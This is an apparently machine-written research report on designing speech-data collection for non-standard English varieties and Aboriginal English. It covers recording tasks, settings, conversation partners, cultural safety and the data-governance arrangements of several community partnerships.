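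| What people did when the device failed | Share | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the request | 83% | All four |
| Spoke louder | 73% | All except Atlanta |
| Slowed down | 71% | All except Atlanta |
| Enunciated more | 67% | All except Atlanta |
| Changed words or phrases | 60% | All except Atlanta |
| Stopped using the technology | 50% | All four |
| Imitated the voice assistant | 27% | All four |

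*This Wasn't Made for Me* can't show how many people switched varieties. Speaking slowly and loudly is not a change of dialect, and a speaker of standard English might do the same on a bad phone line. The Atlanta answer combined switching varieties with any other change in speech. About a quarter of respondents reported imitating the assistant, which comes closest to convergence in Giles's sense. The survey had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, and the researchers recruited some of the Atlanta respondents at a conference of Black engineers, who may think about technology more than most people.

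The open answers are more specific about dialect. A person from the Gulf Coast described using "my white voice" with Siri to get an immediate result. Another compared the effort to "talking to a foreigner". Someone in Atlanta had "learned to adjust my dialect" for recognisers and wished to speak normally. The remark about Siri is especially relevant to the data companies collect, because it suggests that some people now shift dialect without waiting for the device to fail.

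Both studies rely on self-reports. Neither compared recordings of the same person talking to a device and to a relative, so they provide no figures equivalent to Alim's 11% and 80%.

### The loop through product logs

When people alter their speech for a device, the altered speech can end up in the data that developers use to improve the device. Howard University and Google, which together collected 600 hours of African American English from 32 US states, reported that existing speech data lacked natural examples of it. They attributed this to products having conditioned Black users to change their voices. They added that even where African American English occurs in product data, it is difficult to use because speakers switch between varieties.

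This suggests a feedback loop. When a recogniser fails on a variety, people who speak it shift towards the standard. The shifted speech accumulates in the logs, developers train the next version on those logs, and it fails on the same variety again. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Recognisers make more errors on the variety | Researchers have measured this in many audits |
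| Its speakers alter their speech as a result | Users report it, but the two studies did not measure it in recordings |
| Altered speech displaces natural speech in the logs | Howard and Google state it, without giving figures |
| Developers train new versions on those logs | An inference for most products, since companies often keep their training data secret |
| The new version still fails on natural speech | An inference from how recognisers learn |

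The third link could be strong even if most users never shifted towards the standard, because people also stop using the product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of a product's 100 users speak the variety. Five of them leave, and the other five shift in 60% of their requests. If all remaining users make the same number of requests, natural speech in the variety makes up about 2% of the log (2 parts in 95). It would have been 10% if nobody had left or shifted.

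Logs may still hold some natural speech in failed first attempts. Most people in the American survey said they repeated a request that a device got wrong, so a log could contain the natural version followed by an altered one. The failed attempt is a valuable training example if people who know the variety transcribe it. But it is lost if the developers keep only successful requests, and if they train on the recogniser's own transcript, the next version learns the same mistake. How often either happens is unknown.

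Developers who track only the error rate on logged requests could also miss the loop and mistake a falling rate for a better recogniser. Even if the recogniser has not changed, the rate falls as users learn which way of speaking works, and it falls further when the users with the worst results leave.

To test this directly, researchers would need to record the same people making the same requests to a device and to a relative, and count several dialect features in each set of recordings. They could then train one recogniser on the requests to the device and another on an equal number of requests to relatives, and test both on natural speech. If the two recognisers performed similarly, that would mean logs do less harm than the loop implies.

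The habit of shifting towards the standard when talking to machines may also affect recordings made specially for training. Many people who join such a project already own a phone that misrecognises their speech. If they record alone, by talking to an app, they may speak in the way that works on their phone, even when the app only stores the sound without recognising it.

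## Choosing the recording task, the setting and the conversation partner

Planners choose what people do during a recording session, where they do it and who is listening, and talking alone to an app is only one option. These choices affect how far people shift towards the standard variety, how much of the audio is usable and how much it costs to transcribe.

### Reading sentences aloud

In a reading task, the participant reads a sentence from a screen, and that sentence also serves as the transcript. CLEAR Global's *TWB Voice Playbook*, a guide to collecting speech in languages with little data, treats reading as the usual first step for a new language and spontaneous speech as a necessary addition. CLEAR Global notes that people who read aloud speak more formally, in complete sentences and without restarts.

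If the sentence is in the standard language, reading it aloud also removes dialect grammar and vocabulary, because the script fixes every word and its position. A Jamaican who would normally say "Me a nyam di bickle" reads out "I'm eating the food", so the marker "a" and the words "nyam" and "bickle" can't enter the data. Only the accent can remain, and many people standardise that too when they read.

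Some readers will use their own grammar when they read aloud. But if someone reads "They are walking" as "They walking", the sentence on file no longer matches the recording. A checker may reject the clip. If nobody notices the mismatch, training on the clip teaches the recogniser to write "are" where the speaker left it out, which is one of the errors the project was meant to fix.

Planners can write the script in the dialect instead, which guarantees examples of rare forms. The sentences then reflect the writer's idea of the dialect, unless they come from transcripts of real conversations. Speakers also have to read unfamiliar spellings. Aboriginal English, for instance, has no nationally adopted spelling guidelines.

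Dialect scripts can be expensive too. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes about 3,000 hours of speech in five Kenyan languages. People recorded themselves on their phones, some reading sentences in their own language and others answering open prompts.

| AfriVoices-KE | Read sentences | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours collected | 669 | 2,336 |
| Average clip | 6 seconds | 45 to 65 seconds, depending on language |
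| Share rejected | about 1.5% to 5% | 6% to 17% |
| Cost of the text for an hour of speech | 8,000 to 10,000 shillings, if every sentence is new | 5,000 shillings |

The last row compares the cost of writing sentences with the cost of transcribing answers. The project paid 10 Kenyan shillings for each sentence written or translated and needed 800 to 1,000 sentences for an hour of approved speech, so the text for that hour cost 8,000 to 10,000 shillings. Transcribers earned 5,000 shillings (about $38) an hour, presumably per hour of audio. Recording read speech is therefore cheap only if suitable text already exists or many people read the same sentences. A community that rarely writes its language variety has little text to start from.

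Rejected recordings add less to the cost than transcription does. Even with a 17% rejection rate, a project has to record only about 120 hours to keep 100. Speakers earned 2,000 shillings per approved hour, less than half the transcribers' rate. Transcribers had covered only about 60% of the open answers in Dholuo, one of the five languages.

Reading aloud is still useful. It worked well for local names in Singapore, and accents are easy to compare when everyone reads the same short passage.

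### Answering open prompts

An open prompt lets speakers choose their own words without requiring a conversation partner. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus for which Meta aimed to record ten people per language, for an hour each, in some 350 to 400 languages. Meta supplied more than 1,500 prompts, far more than anyone could use in an hour, so that people could skip those they found dull or uncomfortable. Many wandered off the topic. One speaker began by imagining life as a bird and ended with a detailed account of how local birds nest. Such digressions are useful in speech data because people absorbed in a subject tend to speak more casually.

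Meta's prompts came in English and six other widely spoken languages, and participants answered in their own language. This is riskier on a continuum, where a prompt in standard English supplies words and constructions that people can repeat. Asked "What changes have you noticed in your town?", a speaker may begin "The changes I have noticed are". Wanzare and colleagues told contributors not to repeat the question. Planners could also have someone from the community record the prompts in the local variety. The Kenyan project collected 196 audio and video prompts, but large files and slow connections kept it from using them fully.

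The topic of a prompt also affects which grammar it elicits. CLEAR Global suggests asking for a recipe, directions to a clinic or a description of a typical working day. Recipes and directions consist largely of commands, which give speakers few chances to drop "is" or "are". Describing a typical day should produce more of the habitual "be" of African American English. If a recogniser fails on that form in an audit, planners should ask about routines.

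CLEAR Global aims for answers of 10 to 20 seconds, and the Kenyan app cut people off at 90 seconds. Neither gives speakers much time to become absorbed in a story. Software can split long recordings afterwards, as Keren and colleagues did, so there is little technical reason to keep answers that short.

Retakes can also make speech less spontaneous. In its recording guidelines, CLEAR Global tells contributors to redo answers that contain hesitations or unfinished sentences, although it advises making recordings for speech recognition "as natural and varied as possible". A second attempt is partly rehearsed, and the speaker has just learned that the first wasn't good enough. It would be better to allow retakes only for technical faults or when speakers regret something they said.

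Open prompts also can't make up for narrow recruitment. Wanzare and colleagues gave priority to dialects common in the media, and all their Somali recordings are in the dialect that serves as the written standard. Across the five languages, 64% of contributors had been to college or university, and 2.6% had only primary education. The speech is spontaneous, but much of it probably comes from people whose speech is more standard than is typical in their community.

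### Describing pictures

Pictures avoid the problem of wording and suit people who don't read comfortably. CLEAR Global recommends pictures of familiar local scenes that don't show recognisable private individuals or remind people of conflict, disaster or illness. It advises replacing any picture that keeps producing short or confused answers.

Many picture descriptions are phrases such as "A man selling fish". Speakers of standard English leave out "is" in captions like this too, so its absence isn't evidence of dialect. Describing a picture to someone who can see it also resembles a school exercise. Planners can instead ask speakers what the scene reminds them of, or have them describe it to a friend who can't see it.

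### Interviews and direct questions

An interviewer can follow up on short answers and cover the same topics with every speaker, which makes speakers easier to compare. However, interviews usually produce careful speech. With speakers of Aboriginal English, an interview may also fail because it relies on direct questions, which Indigenous people in Australia tend to find awkward or offensive, according to Hutchinson and colleagues.

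Aboriginal interviewees may answer a question with "I don't know". The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Common difficulties facing Aboriginal witnesses* explains that this can be literally true or can express disapproval of the way the question was put. Interviewees may also show "gratuitous concurrence", which the linguist Diana Eades describes as saying yes to a question whether or not one agrees with it or even understands it. *Judicial understandings of Aboriginality and language use* (Eades, 2016) traces reports of it back to the mid-1800s. It also occurs among people whose grammar is close to general Australian English, so an interviewer can't assume that they will treat questions in the mainstream way.

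If an interviewer asks "Did you grow up here?", "Was it a big family?" and "Did you all go fishing?", and the speaker answers "yeah" each time, the recording contains 15 words from the interviewer and three from the speaker. The answers may also be untrue. This matters if the project uses the reply to "Do you talk like this at home?" as a label, and it matters even more if the question was whether the person agrees to be recorded. In 2022 an Australian court recognised that minimal answers that sound like agreement may not be consent, according to the University of New England's *Dr Diana Eades*. Asking people to explain the project in their own words is safer than asking whether they understand it.

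Interviewers can also misread silence. In many Western interviews, a pause of more than about a second suggests that the speaker has nothing to say, but Eades reports that silence is a productive part of much Aboriginal conversation. An interviewer who fills it with another question may cut off the answer. Quality checks can also penalise pauses. Long pauses were the most common critical audio fault in Meta's collection, and excessive pauses or slow speech accounted for 9% of rejections in the Kenyan one. A project on Aboriginal English that copied these rules could reject ordinary talk.

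Most of this evidence comes from police stations and courtrooms, where the questioner has power over the person answering. Gratuitous concurrence may be rarer in a friendly recording session, and nobody seems to have measured how much less people say because of it. But prompts can easily be worded to avoid it. One of CLEAR Global's sample prompts asks whether people think it is important to preserve local languages, which they can answer with just "yes". A better prompt would be "Tell us about a word your grandparents used."

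### Conversation between friends

Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues (2023), in *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*, had speakers talk to a friend instead of an interviewer. Each pair recorded their own video calls for 20 to 60 minutes, with suggested topics such as hobbies in case they needed them. The first release contains almost 40 hours of English from speakers of 51 first languages. Whisper, then one of the best recognisers available, had a word error rate of 19.7% on the test conversations, against 2.7% on clean read speech from LibriSpeech. That gap combines the effects of accent, casual style and two people talking, so it doesn't measure how much the choice of task contributed.

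The design is cheap to organise because nobody has to travel. Each speaker received £10 for every 15 minutes, so an hour of conversation between two friends cost £80 in fees. But the call software stored both voices in one audio channel, so the researchers could compute only one error rate per conversation, and they compared accents only where both friends spoke the same variety. Recording each person on a separate device would have avoided this.

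All the speakers also read a standard passage before their conversation. This lets researchers compare how the same person reads and talks, but reading first may make people speak more carefully in the conversation. It would be safer to leave the reading until the end.

Recording friends also doesn't guarantee everyday speech if they don't normally use the variety together. The Edinburgh questionnaire covered how long the partners had known each other and whether they usually spoke English to each other. A Jamaican project should ask the same questions, with Patois in place of English.

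### Yarning

Yarning is an Indigenous Australian form of conversation and storytelling. People also use the word for any chat, but *Yarning as protected space* (Barlo, 2020) describes it as a formal strategy for negotiating and sharing information, which depends on relationships and responsibilities. Yarning addresses two of the problems with interviews. It needs no list of questions, and it usually takes place in a group, where people feel less self-conscious than alone with a researcher.

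Bessarab and Ng’andu (2010), in *Yarning About Yarning as a Legitimate Method in Indigenous Research*, distinguish four types:

- **Social yarning** comes first. The researcher and participant exchange news, jokes and personal background, sometimes over more than one meeting, and the participant decides how far to trust the researcher.
- **Research topic yarning** is relaxed but has a purpose, a beginning and an end.
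- **Collaborative yarning** is a discussion of ideas or findings, for example between researchers.
- **Therapeutic yarning** begins when someone discloses something traumatic. The researcher drops the topic and listens.

During the social yarn, people decide what they are willing to say, so a project needs to allow for the extra meetings rather than skip them to save time.

Yarning is hard to keep on topic, and interrupting an Elder is disrespectful. Both researchers sometimes interrupted anyway, then discovered while transcribing that the apparent digression had been leading to the point. Straying off topic hardly affects speech collection, because a digression can be as useful as an answer for training a recogniser, but the planner does lose control over the content.

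The largest example in the sources on Aboriginal English is *The Yarning Corpus* (2024), with 517,600 words from 58 people in Perth, aged 10 to 88. That is about an hour of talk each, at 150 words a minute. Celeste Rodriguez Louro, a linguist, and Glenys Collard, a Nyungar woman and language worker, went out with cameras and no prepared questions. Many people told stories of racism and police violence. A woman they met outside a medical centre talked about her nephew, who had died in prison. She was sure he had been killed. A family may not want a story like hers in a public dataset, and Hutchinson and colleagues, who expect to release their recordings, chose prepared prompts instead.

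Group yarning is also hard to transcribe. People talk over each other, vary their volume widely and convey some of their meaning through gesture and facial expression, which audio doesn't capture. Video helps the transcriber, but the speech recogniser still receives only the audio.

The speech in the corpus is acrolectal, so the method did not by itself bring in the heavier forms. No one has published a comparison of the same speakers yarning and being interviewed. The case for yarning rests on the fieldworkers' experience and on what linguists know about direct questions. That is enough to justify a trial. A project could record a few people both ways and count the dialect features in each recording.

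### Home, community place or studio

Hutchinson and colleagues point out that recording at home is more comfortable than visiting a university or company office. But recording only at home leaves out people who don't have one. Rodriguez Louro and Collard note that in 2016 Aboriginal people made up 3.7% of Western Australia's population but 29.1% of its homeless people. They therefore also recorded in parks, and found four of their speakers in one of them. Collard recalled participants as ["in their own space, feeling safe"]. A familiar park or community centre can offer that to people who would not want a researcher in their house.

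Homes and parks are noisy. Meta's checkers counted traffic, strong wind and a crowing rooster as critical faults, and they always counted a second voice in the background as one. In Kenya, background noise accounted for 31% of rejections, even though the app checked noise levels before it accepted a recording. The app required a signal-to-noise ratio of about 40 decibels, meaning the speech had to have about 10,000 times the power of the noise. Such a limit favours people who have a quiet room to themselves and excludes recordings from the kitchens and buses where people will use the recogniser.

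A studio keeps out background noise and gives each speaker a good microphone. CLEAR Global recommends controlled, noise-free spaces for recording computer voices, where every sound matters. For speech recognition, natural speech is usually more useful than clean sound, because developers can add noise to a quiet recording later but can't restore dialect grammar that the speaker avoided. The best compromise is often a quiet corner of a familiar place, with a lapel microphone on each person. Planners should reject a clip for noise only when someone who knows the variety can't make out the words.

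Sanabria and colleagues expected people to be less self-conscious when recording themselves without a researcher in the room, but this also means no researcher is there to notice a covered microphone. Wanzare and colleagues report that their app crashed often in the early stages and didn't run reliably on older budget phones, which kept some people from taking part. People alone with a phone may also use the "Alexa" voice that the Mozilla Foundation wanted to get beyond when it added spontaneous speech to Common Voice. A local helper can address both the technical problems and the "Alexa" voice by setting up the equipment, checking the sound and then leaving two friends to talk.

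### Stranger, community member or friend

Strangers are the easiest partners to schedule, and a few trained ones can talk with many speakers. But the Californian teenagers moved furthest towards the standard when talking to strangers, so strangers make sense mainly when the recogniser's users will also be talking to strangers.

A community member can recruit people whom an outsider would not reach. In the Perth park, the four women looked to Collard before they spoke to Rodriguez Louro, and Collard signalled approval with a glance. Rodriguez Louro's presence did not stop them from talking, though it may have affected how they talked. The sessions used yarning, but Collard also led the fieldwork, so the sessions' success can't be credited to yarning alone.

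Belonging to the speaker's community doesn't guarantee that someone will be a good conversation partner. Bessarab, who is Aboriginal, still interrupted participants while listening for academic terms. People may speak more carefully and respectfully to an Elder or local official, and they may avoid private matters with someone who knows their relatives. Planners should let speakers choose among several partners and train those partners to wait through silences.

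Friends are the best choice for everyday talk, but they gossip about third parties and refer to things that a transcriber can't identify. They also tend to resemble each other in age, schooling and neighbourhood, so 20 people recorded as ten pairs of friends usually cover less variety than 20 people recruited separately. Recruiting more pairs from different social networks makes up for this.

### Matching the session to the use

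For dictation, planners can ask people to dictate messages for a particular relative, so that they still speak to a device but have a reason to use their own variety. Captioning systems have to handle many kinds of mostly unscripted talk, and people reading the captions may not know the variety well enough to correct mistakes, so the training data needs plenty of natural conversation.

Call centres are the exception to the preference for recording friends, because callers speak to strangers. If callers shift towards the standard variety, the recogniser has to handle that shifted speech. The Kenyan collection has about 91 hours of open answers on customer care, but they are monologues and lack the exchange with an agent. Acted calls with a realistic goal are closer to real ones. They should include direct questions, because agents ask them, although even a perfect transcript of "yes" won't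 show whether the caller agreed.

| Intended use | Task | Setting | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation | Messages in the speaker's own words | Own phone, wherever the person sends messages | Nobody present; each message is for a friend or relative |
| Captions | Conversation, or yarning if the speakers agree to how the project will use their stories | Home or community place, with a microphone for each person | Friends, or a community member they trust |
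| Call centre | Acted calls, such as replacing a lost bank card | Telephone call from home | A stranger playing the agent |

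## Making the collection culturally safe

A session at home with a trusted partner can still do harm if the speaker feels judged, or if a painful family story ends up on a company's servers. Participants determine what is culturally safe, and this covers everything from the topics of conversation to what happens to the recordings years later.

### From nursing to speech collection

Cultural safety comes from nursing in New Zealand. In the late 1980s, health and education leaders met to discuss the poor health of many Māori and the large number of Māori students leaving nursing courses. Students had raised concerns about their own safety in schools built around a single culture. Irihapeti Ramsden, a Māori nurse and educator, developed cultural safety with other Māori nurses. In 1992 the Nursing Council of New Zealand made it a requirement of nursing and midwifery education, as *Why cultural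 safety rather than cultural competency is required to achieve health equity* recounts. Ramsden told its history together with her own in *Cultural Safety and Nursing Education in Aotearoa and Te Waipounamu* (2002).

Ramsden distinguished cultural safety from cultural awareness, which means recognising that cultures differ. *Exploring experiences with sensitivity to cultural practices among birth attendants in Kenya* describes her scheme as a progression. Awareness leads to sensitivity, in which professionals reflect on themselves and accept the differences as legitimate, and sensitivity can lead to safety. Attention moves from the patient's customs to the professional's own culture and power.

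A speech team shows cultural awareness when it learns that direct questions can offend speakers of Aboriginal English and removes those questions from the script. To work towards cultural safety, the team would also have to ask why a university or company gets to choose the topics, and give speakers real ways to change or end the session.

Curtis, Loring and colleagues (2025), in *Refining the definitions of cultural safety, cultural competency and Indigenous health*, warn that teaching professionals about other cultures can encourage stereotypes. For example, a fieldworker who has learned that Aboriginal people like to yarn might press a group yarn on someone who would rather talk to one cousin. Curtis and colleagues still want professionals to have some cultural knowledge, but observe that most cultural safety courses teach little else.

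### Why the participant is the judge

Professionals can't certify that their own work is culturally safe because they may not notice how their manner or institution affects people. A linguist may see a friendly chat where the speaker sees another official taking notes. Ramsden wanted a way for people to say whether a service was safe for them "to approach and use", as quoted in *Release of the National Scheme's Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Health and Cultural Safety Strategy*. Because her test includes whether a service is safe to approach, it also covers people who never come.

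A survey of participants leaves out people who were invited but did not take part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team invites 100 people, 60 make recordings, and 54 of those later say they felt safe. The team could report that 90% felt safe, though only 54% of the people it invited said so. Some of the 40 who made no recordings may have been busy, but others may have distrusted the project.

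Asking people at the end of a session whether they felt comfortable is also unreliable, since a speaker may say yes out of politeness or gratuitous concurrence. Someone outside the team whom the community trusts could ask a few days later and invite people to describe what they would change. The team can also watch what people do. Those who come back, bring relatives or ask for a passage to be deleted probably feel able to take part on their own terms. If nobody ever asks for a deletion, all may be well, or people may not believe they are allowed to ask.

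No standard questionnaire can establish whether a collection is culturally safe. Curtis and colleagues describe the tools for measuring cultural safety as underdeveloped and mostly limited to self-assessment and weak measures of process, such as whether staff attended a course. They also point out that safety applies to the people who deliver a service. In a speech project, these include local fieldworkers, whose relatives may hold them responsible if the recordings are misused.

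### The CARE principles

Cultural safety concerns how a project treats people. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) cover who benefits from data about Indigenous peoples and who controls it.

| Principle | What it asks of a speech collection |
|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The community gains from the recordings, for example through paid work and a recogniser that works for its members |
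| Authority to control | The community decides who may use the recordings and for what |
| Responsibility | The team keeps up its relationships, passes on skills and tells the community how it is using the recordings |
| Ethics | The team puts people's rights and welfare first at every stage and considers harm from later uses |

Authority to control is the hardest to satisfy with ordinary paperwork. A speaker can sign a consent form for the use of their voice but may not have the right to share a story they tell, because it may belong to a family or be restricted to certain people.

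Hutchinson and colleagues expect their corpus to be open access, in line with both CARE and the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (usable with other data and software) and reusable. The two sets of principles conflict here. FAIR encourages researchers to share data widely, but once anyone can download the recordings, the community can no longer decide who uses them. Hutchinson and colleagues make open access subject to further advice from the project's Indigenous committee, so they could still restrict it.

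The CARE principles rest partly on Indigenous peoples' claims to sovereignty, so they don't apply directly to speakers of African American English or Jamaican Creole. But a planner working with those communities can still ask who benefits, who decides, who reports back and what could go wrong later.

### The Google and University of Western Australia project

The Aboriginal English Voices project is the fullest published example of these ideas applied to speech recognition. Google funds it and chose its goal of improving recognition for First Nations people in Australia. The company looked for partners whom Aboriginal communities already knew and found Celeste Rodriguez Louro and Glenys Collard, who have worked together since 2018. Collard, who speaks Aboriginal English as a first language, directs the project with Rodriguez Louro.

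Before the funding was secure, the team asked Aboriginal scholars to join an Indigenous Advisory Committee. Its members include Clint Bracknell, a Nyungar academic who has worked on how to collect and archive Indigenous material safely, and Sharon Davis, an education leader from the Bardi and Kija peoples of the Kimberley in the state's far north. The committee meets online every quarter to hear a report and give critical feedback. At its first meeting it discussed how to collect the speech safely, and at later ones how to share it and how to ensure that most of the research assistants are Indigenous.

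All the fieldwork assistants are First Nations people. Hutchinson and colleagues name three besides Collard, and all four are Nyungar, from the southwest. The project also covers the Pilbara, Queensland and Alice Springs, where a Nyungar fieldworker could still be a stranger. According to SBS's *Google and language researchers team up to teach AI Aboriginal English*, the university planned to recruit and train assistants in different parts of the country, which would solve much of this problem.

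Goorlil Consulting, an Indigenous-owned firm in Canberra, designed picture prompts to start people talking. The seven published examples cover food, fishing, sport, visiting family, hanging out at the shops, fun times and funny jokes, and motorcars. The prompts avoid direct questions and steer the talk away from restricted knowledge.

Participants can record in their own homes. Hutchinson (2025) reports in *A partnership with The University of Western Australia to improve speech technology* that the methods also draw on storytelling and group settings, with an Aboriginal fieldworker leading.

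The team pays participants and says it designed the process to be safe and convenient, but gives no rates. Hutchinson and colleagues relate payment to the income gap between Indigenous and other Australians, whose median incomes differ by around 23%. A planner should let participants keep their fee if they later withdraw a recording, because otherwise those who need the money most will find it hardest to change their minds.

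Indigenous assistants led by Collard will check the audio and transcripts and erase unsafe material before anyone else receives them. Unsafe material includes stories about specific people and places, Indigenous knowledge, trauma and loss. SBS, however, reported that the advisory committee would do the vetting. Either way, a project should tell participants who will hear the uncut version, since a neighbour or relative may be among them.

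The screening can make recognition worse. Hutchinson describes a protocol for deleting text that mentions people, places, dates or other cultural information unsafe for others to use. Applied strictly, it would remove many of the names people use when they ask a phone to call a sister or find a town. Recognisers already do badly on local names, as the Singapore recordings showed. The team could compensate with a separate set of sentences containing public place names and common first names, once the relevant communities had approved the names.

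Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) covers knowledge, stories and other heritage that belong to a community, much of which copyright law doesn't protect. The university's researchers negotiated an ICIP clause into the agreement with Google, signed in November 2023. In the clause, the parties acknowledge that Australian protocols "may be relevant" and agree to work out together how far these should apply. They name one example, a 2019 guide to using First Nations cultural property in the arts.

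The clause gives the university grounds to raise ICIP, but it commits Google only to discussion, not to any particular protocol. It also places that discussion within the term of the research, though Google may use the models for years afterwards. Other parts of the agreement may be stricter. A planner negotiating a similar contract should try to name the protocols that apply, specify who decides disputes, and make the terms last as long as the models do.

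The university owns the recordings and controls their licensing. Google receives a licence to use them commercially and owns any models it builds with them. The Language Data Commons of Australia, a national repository that advised the team on governance, allows each collection to have its own licence and access conditions, so the university could store the recordings there without making them public.

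### What has come of the project

In February 2025, SBS reported that Google was due to add Aboriginal English to its services in mid-2026, but that cultural sensitivities and a lack of reference materials could delay this. Neither Google nor its partner, the University of Western Australia, appears to have announced a launch or a release of the recordings since then. The university's page *The Language Lab*, which also advertises a December 2026 conference, still describes datasets that the partnership "will build". Such pages are often out of date, so this wording is weak evidence of how much speech the team has recorded.

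The project has produced jobs and training. The same page lists four research assistants, three of them Nyungar, and one of these, Katrina Cox, hopes the work will develop her research skills. In *First Nations people to benefit from inclusive technology partnership* (2025), the university also promised work for First Nations consultants and communities. These benefits don't depend on the recogniser, but they reach far fewer people than a working recogniser would.

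### When safety limits what people talk about

In earlier recordings, unstructured yarning brought out everyday talk but also painful stories, and Rodriguez Louro and Collard keep those recordings closed to outsiders. A collection for Google was expected to be open access and could not be protected in the same way, so they ruled out unstructured yarning from the start and recommended prompts.

Avoiding trauma and loss in the prompts may have made the speech less natural, because it rules out one of the best-known ways to elicit casual speech, Labov's emotional stories. The pictures of fun times and funny jokes may also elicit casual speech, since people can get just as carried away telling a funny story about an uncle's car.

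Nobody seems to have measured how natural speech from picture prompts is compared with free conversation. *WAXAL* reports on a Google Research project in which speakers of African languages described images on more than 50 topics. Google reports that this gave more natural speech than traditional methods, and contrasts it with reading from scripts. Picture prompts are therefore probably better than reading, but the result doesn't show how they compare with free conversation.

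Safety and naturalness conflict only over some choices. An Aboriginal fieldworker and a familiar room should help with both. People may also talk more freely about fishing if they trust the team to delete a relative's name that slips out. The two goals conflict when a project wants to leave topics unrestricted and share the recordings widely. It can protect the speakers by limiting the sharing, as the earlier yarning project did, or by limiting the topics, as the Google project did.

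A project could also train the recogniser on prompted speech and test it on closed yarning recordings. University staff would run the test on their own computers, so the audio stayed on site, and publish only the error rates. If the recogniser did much worse on yarning than on prompted talk of similar sound quality, the team would know that the prompts had left something out. The people in the yarning recordings would first have to agree to this use, because they gave their stories for a study of language, not a test of a company's product.

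The older recordings could also help measure how the prompts affect style. The team could count dialect features in both collections, using speakers of similar age from Perth, and publish the counts without the audio. This would be a rougher check than recording the same people both ways, because the two groups of speakers would differ.

### Howard University and Te Hiku Media

Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, worked with Google on a similar plan for African American English. *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* (Heldreth, 2023) announced that the aim was to collect "unaccommodated" speech, meaning speech that people have not altered to suit a device. Members of the community led the work, whereas Google had previously collected speech from underrepresented groups through outside vendors, who did not always know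 the culture.

The team held events in several cities, where local Black panellists discussed culture and technology. Lucretia Williams, who led the project, wanted people to be able to ask "uncomfortable questions regarding data privacy". At the end of each event, the team invited the audience to sign up for three weeks of recording, so people could see who was asking for their voices before they decided. The method probably favoured people interested enough in technology to attend, so some of the speakers whose speech is furthest from the standard may have been missing.

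David Green, a specialist in African American English at Howard, said the team was helping participants draw on their experiences and "bring out different regional dialects". This could help people who have learned to hide their dialect from devices. But some may exaggerate their dialect, as the performers on Ocracoke did for visitors, if they think the researchers want a strong accent.

WTOP's *Speech recognition programs don't get everything right, especially if you're Black* (June 2025) reported on the finished 600-hour collection. Howard University owns the data and its licensing, and Google can use the data to improve its products. Apart from Google, only researchers and institutions within the historically Black colleges and universities may use it at first, which is much narrower access than the Australian team expects for its corpus. Howard will consider outsiders later and intends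 to give priority to those whose work fits its values.

This arrangement gives Black institutions a head start with data about their own communities, but it also makes the collection harder to check. Independent researchers elsewhere can't yet count its dialect features or test whether the speech is unaccommodated, and neither Howard nor Google reported such checks when announcing the project or the release.

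In a third model, a community organisation builds the technology itself. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, does this through its language technology project, Papa Reo, which Hutchinson and colleagues cite as a community-led alternative to the usual way of working. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings people have given it, and its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship. Anyone using the data must respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers consented to and pass benefits back to Māori.

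| | Western Australia and Google | Howard and Google | Te Hiku Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the recordings | The university | The university | A Māori broadcaster |
| What the company gets | A commercial licence, and ownership of its models | Use in its own products | Nothing without permission |
| Access for others | Open access expected, if the committee agrees | Historically Black institutions first | Uses that meet the terms of the licence |

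A single guardian would be harder to find for Aboriginal English. Its speakers belong to many peoples across Australia, and an organisation with authority in Nyungar Country has none in Alice Springs. Regional custodians might work better. The Language Lab already has a research agreement with the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura Aboriginal Corporation in the Pilbara, which has its own language team. Such a body could hold the recordings from its region and license them to the wider project. The planners would then have to negotiate several licences, and if a region refused, they would have to accept a gap in the training data.

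Communities can also contribute to a shared collection instead of building their own. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points to Mozilla's speech collections, for which people record their own languages and check the results. This gives many communities a cheap way to start. But taking part doesn't by itself determine who may profit from the data, so planners still need to read the licence.

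### Who chose the goal, and who can refuse?

Hutchinson and colleagues accept that their project did not come from the community. Google chose better speech recognition as the goal, and they acknowledge that this prevented Indigenous people from exercising full control. A community that set its own priorities might have put health services or language teaching first, or wanted nothing from Google.

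Many speakers do seem to want voice technology. In Rodriguez Louro's interviews, people hoped that devices would learn to understand Aboriginal accents and words such as "dardy", and spoke of "feeling cool" when a device understood them. They also cautioned that not all Aboriginal people sound the same. Collard wants to give her community the choice. *This Wasn't Made for Me* reports similar frustration in the United States, where 80% of the respondents in Tucson, most of them Native American, had given up on voice technology.

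That reply supports the goal, but it doesn't answer the objection about control. People can welcome a product and still have had no say in whether it was built. The Tucson figure is also ambiguous, since people who stopped using the technology may want a better version or may have lost interest. A planner can reduce the problem by asking the community which uses it wants before setting a budget, and by being willing to drop the project if it wants none.

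Critics object more harshly that participation can be a façade, or "participation-washing", in which advisers make a project look respectable while the company makes the decisions. Hutchinson and colleagues raise this danger themselves and concede that having Indigenous participants does not make a project equitable.

Indigenous involvement in this project appears to have been more than decorative. Indigenous people lead the fieldwork, design the prompts, screen the recordings and appear as authors. The committee spent its first meeting on how to collect the data. Rodriguez Louro and Collard also rejected the method that would probably have given Google the most natural speech, and the project followed their advice.

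Other facts partly support the critics. The published description calls the committee advisory and mentions no power to stop the work. The two members it names now also hold posts at the university, Bracknell as a professor and Davis as an honorary research fellow. Bracknell is deputy chair of the council of the national Indigenous studies institute that wrote one of the project's letters of support. Expertise in this field is scarce and such ties are common in small research communities, but they still make it useful to have at least one adviser with no link to the university or Google.

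The published accounts also come from the project's own team and describe what it did or planned to do. By Ramsden's standard, the people recorded should decide whether the collection was safe, and the team has not yet published the speakers' judgement. Until it does, outsiders can say that the design is careful but cannot conclude that it succeeded.

### Consent to uses nobody has thought of

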